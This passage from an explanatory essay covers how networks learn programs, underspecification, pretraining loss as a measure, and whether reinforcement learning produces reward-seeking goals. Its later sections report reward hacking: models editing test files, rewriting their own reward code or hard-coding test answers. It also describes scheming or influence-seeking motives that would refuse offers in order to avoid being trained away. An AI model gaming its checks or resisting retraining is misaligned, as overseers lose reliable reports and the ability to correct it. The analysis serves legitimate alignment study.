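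Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network adds. It represents the numbers from 0 to 112 as angles, spaced evenly around a clock face. To add two numbers, it adds their angles, and sums of 113 or more wrap around to start again from 0. The network uses five such clocks, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 of the 113 divisions apart.

Take 60 + 70, which is 130, or 17 after wrapping. On the first clock, 60 sits at division 49, because 14 × 60 = 840 and 840 leaves a remainder of 49 when divided by 113. In the same way, 70 sits at division 76. The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine, which are −0.914 and 0.405 for 60 and −0.468 and −0.884 for 70. Its middle layers combine them with a rule from school trigonometry:

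cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

This gives 0.427 + 0.358, or 0.786 if the terms are added before rounding, which is the cosine for division 12. A similar rule gives the sine. The number 17 is at division 12 on this clock because 14 × 17 = 238, which leaves a remainder of 12.

The last step gives each possible answer c a score:

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(60 + 70 − c)/113)

with k running over the five step sizes. At c = 17 every cosine equals 1, so with equal weights the score is 5. One clock alone would hardly separate the right answer from some wrong ones. On the first clock, 25 scores 0.998. But the other clocks disagree about 25, and its total is only 1.4. The highest total for any wrong answer is 2.6.

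Nanda and colleagues tested this account by examining the weights and then removing parts of the calculation. Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five clocks, reproduced the table of weights from the hidden units to the answers with an error below 0.55% of its size. The hidden units' activity along these patterns closely matched the trigonometric formulas, and 433 of the 512 units mostly followed a single clock. Removing any one clock from the output greatly raised the loss, while removing everything except the five clocks lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten patterns from the hidden units' activity raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

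The table and the calculation both fit the training data, so the training loss alone can't explain why the network moved from one to the other. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay. Their settings shrank every weight by 0.1% at each step, so a weight would lose 63% of its size in 1,000 steps if the gradient did nothing to maintain it. The calculation needs smaller weights than the table. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, their networks never started to generalise on this task, and with enough training data, generalisation wasn't delayed.

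The change was also more gradual than the test accuracy suggests. Nanda and colleagues measured the network's performance on the training pairs with the five clocks removed. It worsened steadily from about step 1,400 to step 9,400 while the ordinary training loss stayed flat, so the network was coming to rely on the clocks long before its test accuracy jumped. The jump came when weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers.

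Other networks have learned related methods. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same kind of algorithm in a network that reads its input one item at a time. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), simple networks without attention use many more clocks than transformers do, and changing the training settings can produce a qualitatively different mechanism. The second paper also cites a proof that the circular solution has the largest margin, which connects that solution to the implicit bias discussed earlier.

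A person would write a shorter program, which adds the numbers and subtracts 113 if the result is 113 or more. If training is biased towards simple programs, they must be simple for the network, as with the bias towards simple functions. The circular method also contains a table, since the network stores a learned position for each of the 113 numbers. And the task is arithmetic with a short exact rule, so this case doesn't show whether training finds programs for tasks that have no such rule.

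### Circuits in an image classifier

In 2020, Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. They looked at which images activated each hidden unit and followed the strongest weights back to earlier layers. Units in the first layers responded to edges and patches of texture, those in later layers to shapes such as curves, and those in still later layers to parts of objects. One unit that responded to cars received strong inputs from units for wheels, windows and car bodies. The researchers called connected groups of units like this "circuits".

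The network uses the same edge detectors for wheels, faces and buildings, as a program reuses a subroutine, which makes it more compact than a network with separate detectors for each category. But stacked convolutional layers combine small neighbourhoods into larger ones whatever the weights are, so part of the hierarchy from edges to objects comes from the architecture rather than from training. The circuits also explain only part of what the network does, whereas Nanda and colleagues could explain almost all of their network's output.

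### Where one program ends and another begins

Defenders of the hypothesis admit a problem with its central term, "program". Programs are discrete, so one either contains a certain subroutine or doesn't, but a network's weights vary continuously. Suppose a network outputs g(x) + w·h(x), where g and h are calculations and w is a weight. With w = 0 it runs only g, and with w = 1 it runs both. At w = 0.001, h is present but hardly affects the output, and no value of w above zero marks the point where h becomes part of the program. For thousands of training steps, the addition network was partly a table and partly a calculation.

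Defining a program by its outputs doesn't help, because a complete table of all 12,769 sums computes the same function as the five clocks, and the hypothesis depends on telling them apart. One suggestion is to look at settings where some weights have no effect. When w is exactly zero, h is like the spare units described earlier, and the network behaves like a smaller one. Singular learning theory studies the geometry of such settings, and some researchers hope to use it to define when a network gains or loses a part, but nobody has yet worked out such a definition for programs in general.

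### How training could avoid an exponential search

Trying programs one by one takes exponential time, while training takes a practical number of steps. The proposed explanation is that simple programs lie along paths to more complex ones, so gradient descent can build up a program piece by piece. Gradient descent learns staircase functions this way, because learning each term makes the next one easier to find.

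With squared error, the loss is a simple bowl as a function of the network's outputs, rather than its weights. If the outputs on the training data move in a straight line towards the correct ones, then after a fraction t of the distance the loss is (1 − t)² times its starting value, so it falls steadily to zero. Any difficulty in training must therefore come from the parameter-function map, which determines how the outputs can move when the weights change. On this account, a good architecture offers fairly direct paths to the functions that matter in practice, and the choice of optimiser is secondary.

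This replaces one open question with another, because no one has shown which programs have such paths. Some short programs certainly don't. Gaussian elimination finds a hidden parity quickly, yet ordinary training fails even when the parity is the same every time. Modern encryption also relies on short programs whose output no efficient method can distinguish from random without the key. If that encryption is secure, no practical learner can find every short program, so the hypothesis can hold only for some of them.

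The addition network doesn't fit the proposed order very well either. It learned the long table first, and weight decay then pushed it toward the compact method. This is evidence that training can end at a simple program, but not that it passes through simpler programs first.

### Objections to the name

Defenders of the view that training finds programs often call the process "program synthesis". Specialists use that term for a field, about 60 years old, that constructs programs from specifications or examples, often with logic solvers or random sampling. One specialist objected that the new use was misleading and suggested "program induction", which usually means learning programs from data. The reply was that "induction" suggests predicting sequences and fits reinforcement learning badly, and that gradient descent seems to construct programs rather than list them. But listing candidates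 is a standard synthesis technique, so this contrast doesn't match how the field uses "synthesis".

The same critic thought the underlying claim was close to trivial, because a program computes a function and training fits functions, so any learner finds programs in some sense. Defenders answer that polynomial regression also fits functions, but nobody expects its coefficients to contain reusable steps. They claim that neural networks can express almost any efficient program and are still biased towards simple ones, though nobody wrote that bias into the loss. The critic found this unsurprising, but expected trained networks to resemble evolved organisms, which are modular in many ways but also have many odd dependencies, and whose solutions are fairly simple but not the simplest possible. This milder view leads to different predictions than the view that training closely approximates Solomonoff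 induction, and several experiments are relevant to this disagreement.

### Orbits without a law of gravity

Kepler described the orbits of the planets before Newton found the law that explains them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits also learns that law. They trained one with 109 million weights on ten million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

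They then fine-tuned the model to output the force on each planet. Newton's law gives its size as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces as training data, and the model's predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. It found a different formula for each of five samples, none of them close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered the correct law every time.

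The test is demanding because a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the training sequences contained little information about that part of the formula. But three of the five formulas also left out distance, which the positions do reveal. A simple program can predict orbits using Kepler's ellipses, without forces. The result therefore doesn't rule out that the model found a compact rule for its own task, but it does show that the model hadn't found the rule that would have helped with the next task.

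Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on a much simpler problem. The input lists moves left or right along a line of five positions, and the model has to predict a legal move. A very short program could do this by tracking the position. After training, all the models made legal predictions every time. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on small data sets in which the answer depended only on the current position, and checked whether the models gave the same answer to different sequences that ended in the same place. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer scored 0.48. An LSTM, an older design that updates a memory after each item, scored 0.78.

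Models fine-tuned to reconstruct boards from the game Othello often got pieces wrong, but the legal moves on the reconstructed board frequently matched those on the true one. The models seemed to group positions by their legal next moves, the information that training had rewarded. Vafa and colleagues also cite 2023 work in which a network recovered the law of gravity from orbits, but only after researchers had built Newton's laws of motion into its architecture.

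### Many rules of thumb

Vafa and colleagues connect their results with a 2024 study by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" instead of one general method. For example, given 47 + 38, one group of units might favour answers in the eighties, and another might favour answers that end in 5. Together they would pick out 85 without carrying a digit. Such rules can work well on familiar sums and fail on longer ones, whereas the usual written method works for numbers of any length.

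It is hard to say whether this refutes the hypothesis, because a collection of small rules whose outputs are added together is also a composition of small operations. The addition network is similar, since each of its clocks supports several answers and only their total identifies one. But five clocks cover every possible sum, while a bag of heuristics may need another rule for each new range of numbers. If the hypothesis counts both as simple programs, it doesn't predict much about how a network will generalise.

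In 2025, Kumar and colleagues raised a different doubt by comparing networks that draw the same picture but were found by different searches. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and outputs its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked the images they liked and the site varied the networks behind them. Kumar and colleagues trained the others with SGD to reproduce Picbreeder images. Changing one weight in a Picbreeder network that drew a skull could open or close the mouth, while changing single weights in the network trained to draw the same skull distorted the image in ways that did not correspond to its parts. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled.

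These networks are tiny, and the trained ones had only one image to learn, so their training didn't reward having a separate control for the mouth. Large models are trained on far more varied data, which might favour better-organised solutions. Still, the comparison shows that a network can fit its data perfectly without containing a well-organised program, and that its internal organisation can depend on the path the search took.

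### Readable neurons

Large language models are the hardest case to judge, and researchers have changed their minds about how well people can interpret them. Single hidden units, called neurons, often respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons. Many researchers therefore studied sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to split the original network's activity into simpler parts.

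Several studies in 2026 looked again at individual neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that describing a computation takes no more neurons than autoencoder features. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for why neurons in InceptionV1 were hard to interpret. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after later improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, also estimated that about 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

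Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates each neuron in a language model and what the neuron adds to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron has triggers that seem unrelated, text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel, but it promotes the word "John" in both cases. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition probably does occur in the shared list of numbers that carries information between layers, where there is more need for compression.

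A network can have readable parts without being a short program. The "John" neuron could just as well be part of a huge store of associations, and Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. The number of parts in use matters too. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describe neurons as sparse. In their test, keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in a model's selected components raised the loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on the loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Larger models may be running longer programs or using more associations at once.

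No one has explained a large language model as completely as Nanda and colleagues explained the model they studied. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding models' mechanisms, which had proved difficult, towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Both teams also had practical reasons for the change, such as the need to investigate misbehaviour in current models, so these decisions are only weak evidence about what the models contain.

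Defenders of the hypothesis point out that a program can be present and still be hard to find. In 2017, Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor running video games and learned little about how it worked, although it was certainly running programs. The comparison is fair, but by the same reasoning a failure to find programs could never count against the hypothesis. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that the field first needs a clearer account of what counts as a computation in a network. Researchers could then compare the length of a network's mechanism with the length of the lookup table it replaces. The mechanism is clearly shorter for addition modulo 113, but nobody knows how to make the comparison for a large language model.

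## What a low loss leaves open about behaviour

Nobody can yet read a large language model's program from its parameters, so developers judge these networks mostly by their scores. A low loss on new text is good evidence of how a network will handle similar text, but it can leave the network's behaviour open for three reasons. Training could have produced several networks that score equally well but act differently. The data may contain no examples of a particular situation, so the network's response to it is untested, even if every training run produces the same response. Or the loss may not measure something people care about, in which case more data of the same kind would not help.

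### Equal scores and different answers

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data resembling the training data.

An epidemic model shows how parameter settings that fit the same data can make different predictions. In a standard model, infected people infect others at a rate β and recover at a rate γ. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − γ, so early case counts determine only the difference between the two rates. With β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1 per day, early growth is 0.2 per day, and 30% of the population is ill at the peak. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.3, early growth is the same, but only 9% are ill at the peak. Both settings fit the early data, so a better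 fitting method could not use those data to decide between them.

D'Amour and colleagues then trained the same image classifier 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged about 76%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged about 20%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary images did not indicate which networks would do better on the pixelated ones.

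McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) found a more extreme case in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They took BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and fine-tuned it 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every copy started from the same pretrained weights and saw the same examples, but the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small output layer differed. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor".

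The copies near 0% were apparently using a shortcut, accepting any conclusion built from the same words as the premise. This shortcut works well on the training data because the data has few counterexamples. Min and colleagues (2020) added examples with the subject and object swapped, and BERT's accuracy on tests of word order rose from 28% to 73% with no effect on the standard test. So more data can close a gap of this kind once someone has noticed it.

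Training a network many times shows where the runs disagree, but agreement between runs is weaker evidence of a correct prediction than it looks. In the earlier example with two weights, gradient descent from zero always reaches the same perfect fit, so it always makes the same prediction for an input that the one training example leaves undecided. Repeating the run would not make that prediction more likely to be right.

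### Language models from different seeds

BERT's copies differed after a short fine-tuning. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, looked at pretraining itself. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with five seeds for each size. At each of 4,662 tokens of held-out text, they compared the predictions of two runs with the Kullback–Leibler divergence

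KL(p‖q) = Σₛ p(s) log(p(s)/q(s))

where p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities the two runs give to s as the next token. It is zero only if the runs agree exactly.

The loss fell throughout training, even while the runs were diverging. Up to about step 16, all the models gave every token nearly the same probability, so they agreed trivially. From then until step 256, they learned how common each word is and grew more alike. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they started to use the preceding text and diverged sharply. After that, they slowly grew more alike again.

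Two models can both improve their predictions while growing further apart from each other. Suppose there are two contexts, each with one correct next word, and both models start by giving the correct word a probability of 0.5 in each context. One model then learns the first context and raises the correct word's probability there to 0.9, while the other does the same in the second context. Each model's loss falls from 0.69 to 0.40, but the average divergence between them rises from zero to 0.44.

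In the last phase, the larger models converged again faster, while the smallest barely did and ended training about as far apart as they had begun. The models began to converge again at about the time they formed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads may stabilise training, though the timing alone can't establish that.

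The average hides differences between kinds of token. The runs converged well on frequent words and function words such as "the" and "of", but less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare tokens they finished further apart than they had started. The data constrain predictions least for rare tokens, so underspecification should be worst there. The same phases appeared when the models had to pick the grammatical sentence from a pair. All these models are tiny by current standards, and it is only a reasonable guess that the trend with size continues.

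The random seed can also determine whether a model acquires an ability at all. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, trained many small transformers on synthetic tasks and found that runs often either clearly succeeded or clearly failed, with few results in between. Larger models were more likely to succeed. Suppose 10% of runs succeed at one size and 90% at the next. A researcher who trains one model of each size then has an 81% chance of seeing failure followed by success, and may report a sudden new ability when only the probability of success has changed. By contrast, van der Wal and colleagues (2025), who produced the extra Pythia runs, found training highly consistent across seeds apart from a few outliers.

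### How alike the insides are

Networks that predict rare words differently might still be organised in the same way. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with three million weights and 16 attention heads from four seeds. For each head and token, they estimated whether changes to the head's weights that raise the overall loss tend to improve or worsen the prediction of that token. This gave each token a list of 16 numbers, which they used to make a map that places tokens with similar lists close together.

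In all four models, the same kinds of token tended to end up in the same parts of the map. For example, word endings formed one region and repeated phrases another. Wang and colleagues describe the maps and their development as "remarkably similar", but the similarity is fairly coarse. At the end of training, a single direction accounted for 95% of the variation in the model they studied most closely, which gives the map its long, thin shape. Four models could share this shape and still differ in many details.

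In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks improve, they converge on a shared representation of the world, whatever their architecture and even if some learn from pictures and others from text. They tested this on about a thousand captioned pictures by comparing each picture's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model's representation with its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model's. The overlap was larger for better language models, but it reached only about 0.16, where 1 would be complete agreement and chance gives about 0.01. They left open whether this was strong or weak alignment.

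Part of the trend may come from the measurements. A popular measure called linear CKA lists, for each network, the dot products between its representations of every pair of examples, then takes the cosine between the two lists. If two unrelated networks output only noise, with p numbers for each of n examples, the score is about p/(p + n). With 1,000 examples, that is 0.09 for networks of width 100 and 0.8 for networks of width 4,000. The score rises with width because unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so in both networks each example resembles only itself. Wider networks would therefore appear to converge even if they had learned nothing.

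Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for such effects in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* by comparing each score with the scores from shuffled examples. After correction, most of the convergence in measures of overall structure disappeared. Networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text still agreed to some extent on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are.

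Even if networks did converge in this way, we could infer less about their behaviour than one might hope. McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT began with identical representations, but after a few hours of fine-tuning they gave different answers to a very simple question.

### What the loss number measures

For a language model, the loss is the average surprise at each token of a text. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". One looks up the probability the model gave to each word before seeing it, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages:

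L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t and T is the number of tokens predicted. If the three words after "I" had probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.05, the terms are 2.3, 0.7 and 3.0, and the loss is 2.0. Perplexity is e raised to this power, here 7.4, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among about seven equally likely words.

A single loss figure averages over many kinds of text. Two models could both have a loss of 1.0 on a mixture of half code and half news, even if one had a loss of 0.5 on the code and 1.5 on the news and the other had the reverse. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) therefore measured how well models fit 546 separate domains of English and code.

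The average loss also weights each situation by how often it occurs. Suppose a choice comes up once in a million tokens, and one model gives the right continuation a probability of 0.99 while another gives it 0.01. Their losses on that token are 0.01 and 4.6. The second model gets the choice wrong nearly every time, but this raises its average loss over all the text by less than 0.000005, which is too small to notice.

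### OpenAI's record

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of its own code. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI methods harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor of data, and proposes the loss as a measure that developers could share.

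Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. The typical probability a model gave to the correct token grew at a relative rate of about 2% a year before the break and about 17% a year after it. The factor of seven depends on how one draws the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range for other fits as roughly four to ten.

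Some of this could be an artefact. The loss is an average per token, so it depends on how a model splits text into tokens. If two models predict a passage equally well, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 90, the second model's loss is 11% higher. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) raises the concern that the figures may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That change came well before 2026, so it would distort the earlier part of the curve more than the recent drop. The held-out sample is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges.

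The drop may be real but not the start of a new trend. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that one of its executives described the model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this reading, a backlog of ordinary progress arrived in a few months, and thirteen models from one company aren't enough to rule that out.

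### Equal loss and unequal ability

According to Techkoll, METR found no break in February to match the one in the loss, either in its own index of capabilities or in that of the research institute Epoch AI. If the loss measured ability directly, ability should have jumped too. Epoch AI scored OpenAI's o3 at 147 in April 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro at 155 that December and GPT-5.4 Pro at 159 the following March, which is about one point a month in both periods. The loss had hardly moved for most of the time before the break. thezvi notes how little it differs between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which is almost three years newer and far more capable.

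Most of that progress came from training after pretraining, particularly reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this point in reply to OpenAI in December 2026, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures. The last column is an index of general capability that Anthropic calculates.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
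| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have nearly equal losses, but their scores differ by up to 22 points. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 to answer immediately. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the model with the lower loss scores ten points higher, so pretraining still mattered when the later training was similar. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

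Techkoll reports that METR's researchers have a tentative explanation for the missing break. Models differ in how well they predict a token and in how well they use many tokens to work through a problem, and scores on the capability indexes depend on both. OpenAI's models improved mainly in the use of tokens up to 2025 and mainly in prediction after that, so a combined score could rise smoothly while each ability improved in bursts.

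Studies of models trained without reinforcement learning disagree on whether equal loss means equal ability. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes on different amounts of text and found that models with the same loss did about equally well on a range of tasks, regardless of size. For some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold. These results support using loss to forecast ability, at least while the architecture and the kind of data stay the same.

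Models with the same pretraining loss can perform differently on later tasks. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained models on simplified languages until they reached the lowest possible loss, which could be calculated. Results on later tasks still varied with the size of the model, the training algorithm and how long training continued after the loss had stopped improving, and models at flatter minima did better. A lower pretraining loss can even go with worse results on later tasks. Springer and colleagues (2025) found that a language model with a billion weights did over 2% worse on standard tests after instruction tuning if it had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens rather than 2.3 trillion.

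Other things being equal, a fall in pretraining loss is a reason to expect more capable models. But two publicly released models usually differ in other ways too.

### Conduct

A low loss does not show that a model tells the truth, because the loss measures how well the model predicts what people write, whether or not it is true. No amount of extra text changes this. Suppose 30% of the answers to a certain question on the internet repeat a popular mistake and the rest are correct. A model minimises its loss by giving the mistake a probability of 30%, for an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 99% has an average loss of 1.39. The more truthful model has the higher loss even though the data cover the question thoroughly and there is a single best solution, so the problem does not come from missing examples or from several solutions fitting equally well.

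A strong predictor must be able to continue both honest and dishonest text, and its loss doesn't determine which it will produce as an assistant. That depends largely on later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, where models learn to be helpful, honest and harmless, among other things. A company could train two copies of one pretrained model towards opposite standards of honesty, and both would have the same pretraining loss. Reinforcement learning has its own score, which can also be incomplete, and the network may learn goals its designers did not intend.

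This matters for Pachocki's proposal, which would use the loss partly as a safety measure. As Kaplan describes it, developers would agree on limits based on the loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models' behaviour well enough. oaoage reports Kaplan's worry that a limit on loss would push developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous way to gain ability. Anthropic wants to track several measures together, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

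## What the training objective says about learned goals

Reinforcement learning searches for weights that earn a high reward, but whether it produces systems that seek reward depends on how, and how far, training raises the reward. Many people conclude from the objective alone that it will. However, reward, like the loss, acts on the weights and need not appear in the network's input. A system that did seek reward would behave well only while good behaviour was rewarded, and might try to take control of the reward process itself.

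### Reward as reinforcement

In reinforcement learning, the network acts as a policy. It takes in a situation s and gives each possible action a a probability π(a|s). The simplest training rule, which PPO and GRPO refine, picks an action at random according to these probabilities, observes the reward R and changes the weights by

θ ← θ + η R ∇ log π(a|s)

The gradient here points in the direction that makes the chosen action more likely in that situation. The reward only scales the weight update, and a negative reward reverses it. The rule doesn't require the network to represent the reward or to act in order to get it.

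Since 2022, critics of the inference have used this rule to argue that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. Suppose trainers press a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations active at that moment, which recognise rubbish and move the arm. If the bin stands in a blue room, the rewards also coincide with blue walls, yet few people would expect the robot to start seeking them. The critics see no more reason to expect it to seek the button. A robot that already valued clean floors might avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of cleaning.

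Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the highest reward, but they assume that the learner keeps trying every action. Suppose a coding model solves a task honestly in half its attempts, for a reward of 1, and fails in nearly all the rest. Once in a million attempts, it edits the test file, for a reward of 2. In 10,000 attempts, it has about a 1% chance of doing so, while thousands of rewards strengthen honest work. In a billion attempts at the same rate, it would edit the file about a thousand times, and each success would make the next more likely. The same reward can therefore lead to different policies depending on how much the search explores.

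This argument applies best to policies trained with rules like the one above. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. AlphaZero is a clear example because it is designed to pursue reward. It plays chess by looking ahead through possible moves and choosing those with the best predicted result.

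Language models are trained on text about graders, rewards and cheating before reinforcement learning begins. If a model already contains a computation like "do whatever will score well", reinforcement learning can strengthen it, as proponents of the reinforcement account have conceded. This is a difficulty for the critics' original argument that a network has no reward-seeking computations to strengthen early in training because it has not yet learned about reward.

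So far there is little evidence of models pursuing the reward signal itself. In the 2024 experiment *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Anthropic trained a Claude model on tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave it a chance to rewrite its own reward code. The model did so in fewer than one trial in 500. Models much more often get a task marked as done in an unintended way, for example by hard-coding the answers that a program's tests expect. A model might do this to get reward, to pass the tests or to look successful, and we can't tell which from the behavior alone.

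### The agent that ran past the coin

In a 2022 experiment, Langosco and colleagues showed that an agent can earn high reward while learning the wrong goal. They trained it on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and earns its reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers later put it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. The agent could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, but it used these skills for something other than getting the coin, a failure called goal misgeneralisation.

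A model with two weights shows how an agent trained with the coin always on the right can learn to move right instead of following the coin. The log-odds of moving right are v + cu, where v is a general push to the right, u is the response to the coin, and the signal c is 0.1 when the coin is on the right and −0.1 when it is on the left. If both weights start at zero, each rewarded move to the right raises u by a tenth as much as v. By the time the agent moves right 99% of the time, v is 4.55 and u is 0.455. Moving the coin to the left then lowers the chance of moving right only to 98.9%. If the signal were a hundred times as strong, the same training would produce an agent that follows the coin and moves right only about 1% of the time when the coin is on the left.

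On the optimisation view, the agent should learn a policy that earns a high reward on the training levels, and it did. Predicting that it would miss the coin also required knowing that the coin's position never varied during training, and that the network learned "go right" more easily than "go to the coin". This is another case of underspecification, here involving goals rather than labels. When the researchers placed the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often.

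### Which motives training selects

Defenders of the inference can accept that reward only reinforces and still argue that enough reinforcement will favour any motive that scores well. Mallen (2025) develops this idea in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. In this model, a motive is a computation that favours actions it predicts will bring about some outcome. It gains influence if those actions cause training to strengthen it. The model describes the system's behaviour and doesn't require a separate component for each motive.

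Suppose a coding agent is rewarded for each test its code passes. If one of ten tests is wrong, an agent whose only goal is correct code passes nine, while one whose goal is to pass tests passes all ten. Training therefore favours the second goal, even if the developers wanted the first. Several kinds of goal can lead to the maximum reward, and they differ mainly in the behaviour they produce outside training. Developers can distinguish some of them by checking whether the agent will do something harmful for a high reward.

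| Motive | Aim | Likely response to the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Reward on the current task | Accepts, even if developers then train the tendency away |
| Influence-seeking | Influence over the model's behaviour once it is in use | Refuses, to avoid being trained away |
| Scheming | A long-term goal that such influence would serve | Refuses, for the same reason |
| A mixture of narrow motives | Things that went with reward in training, such as passing tests | Depends on the mixture |

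Mallen gives a reason to expect training to favor general motives over narrow ones. When training introduces a new kind of task, an agent with only narrow habits may have none that fits, while a reward-seeking agent can work out what will score well. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward, one narrow motive for each may be enough.

Selection also acts only on motives that arise. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without trying some of the cheats that would have been rewarded, so their behaviour stays closer to what they learned in pretraining. An agent punished early for a crude cheat may also never try a subtler version that would have gone unnoticed. The selection model's prediction therefore depends on both how well a motive scores and how likely it was to arise, and the reward determines only the score.

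The reinforcement account describes single updates and the selection account describes their accumulated effect, so the two sides are closer than they seem. Much of their disagreement is about how thoroughly training explores. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen (2026) also points to a large omission, the possibility that a capable system changes its motives by reflecting on them. Such reflection may be the main influence on advanced systems' goals, in which case neither account would predict those goals very well.

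### Learning to game the grader

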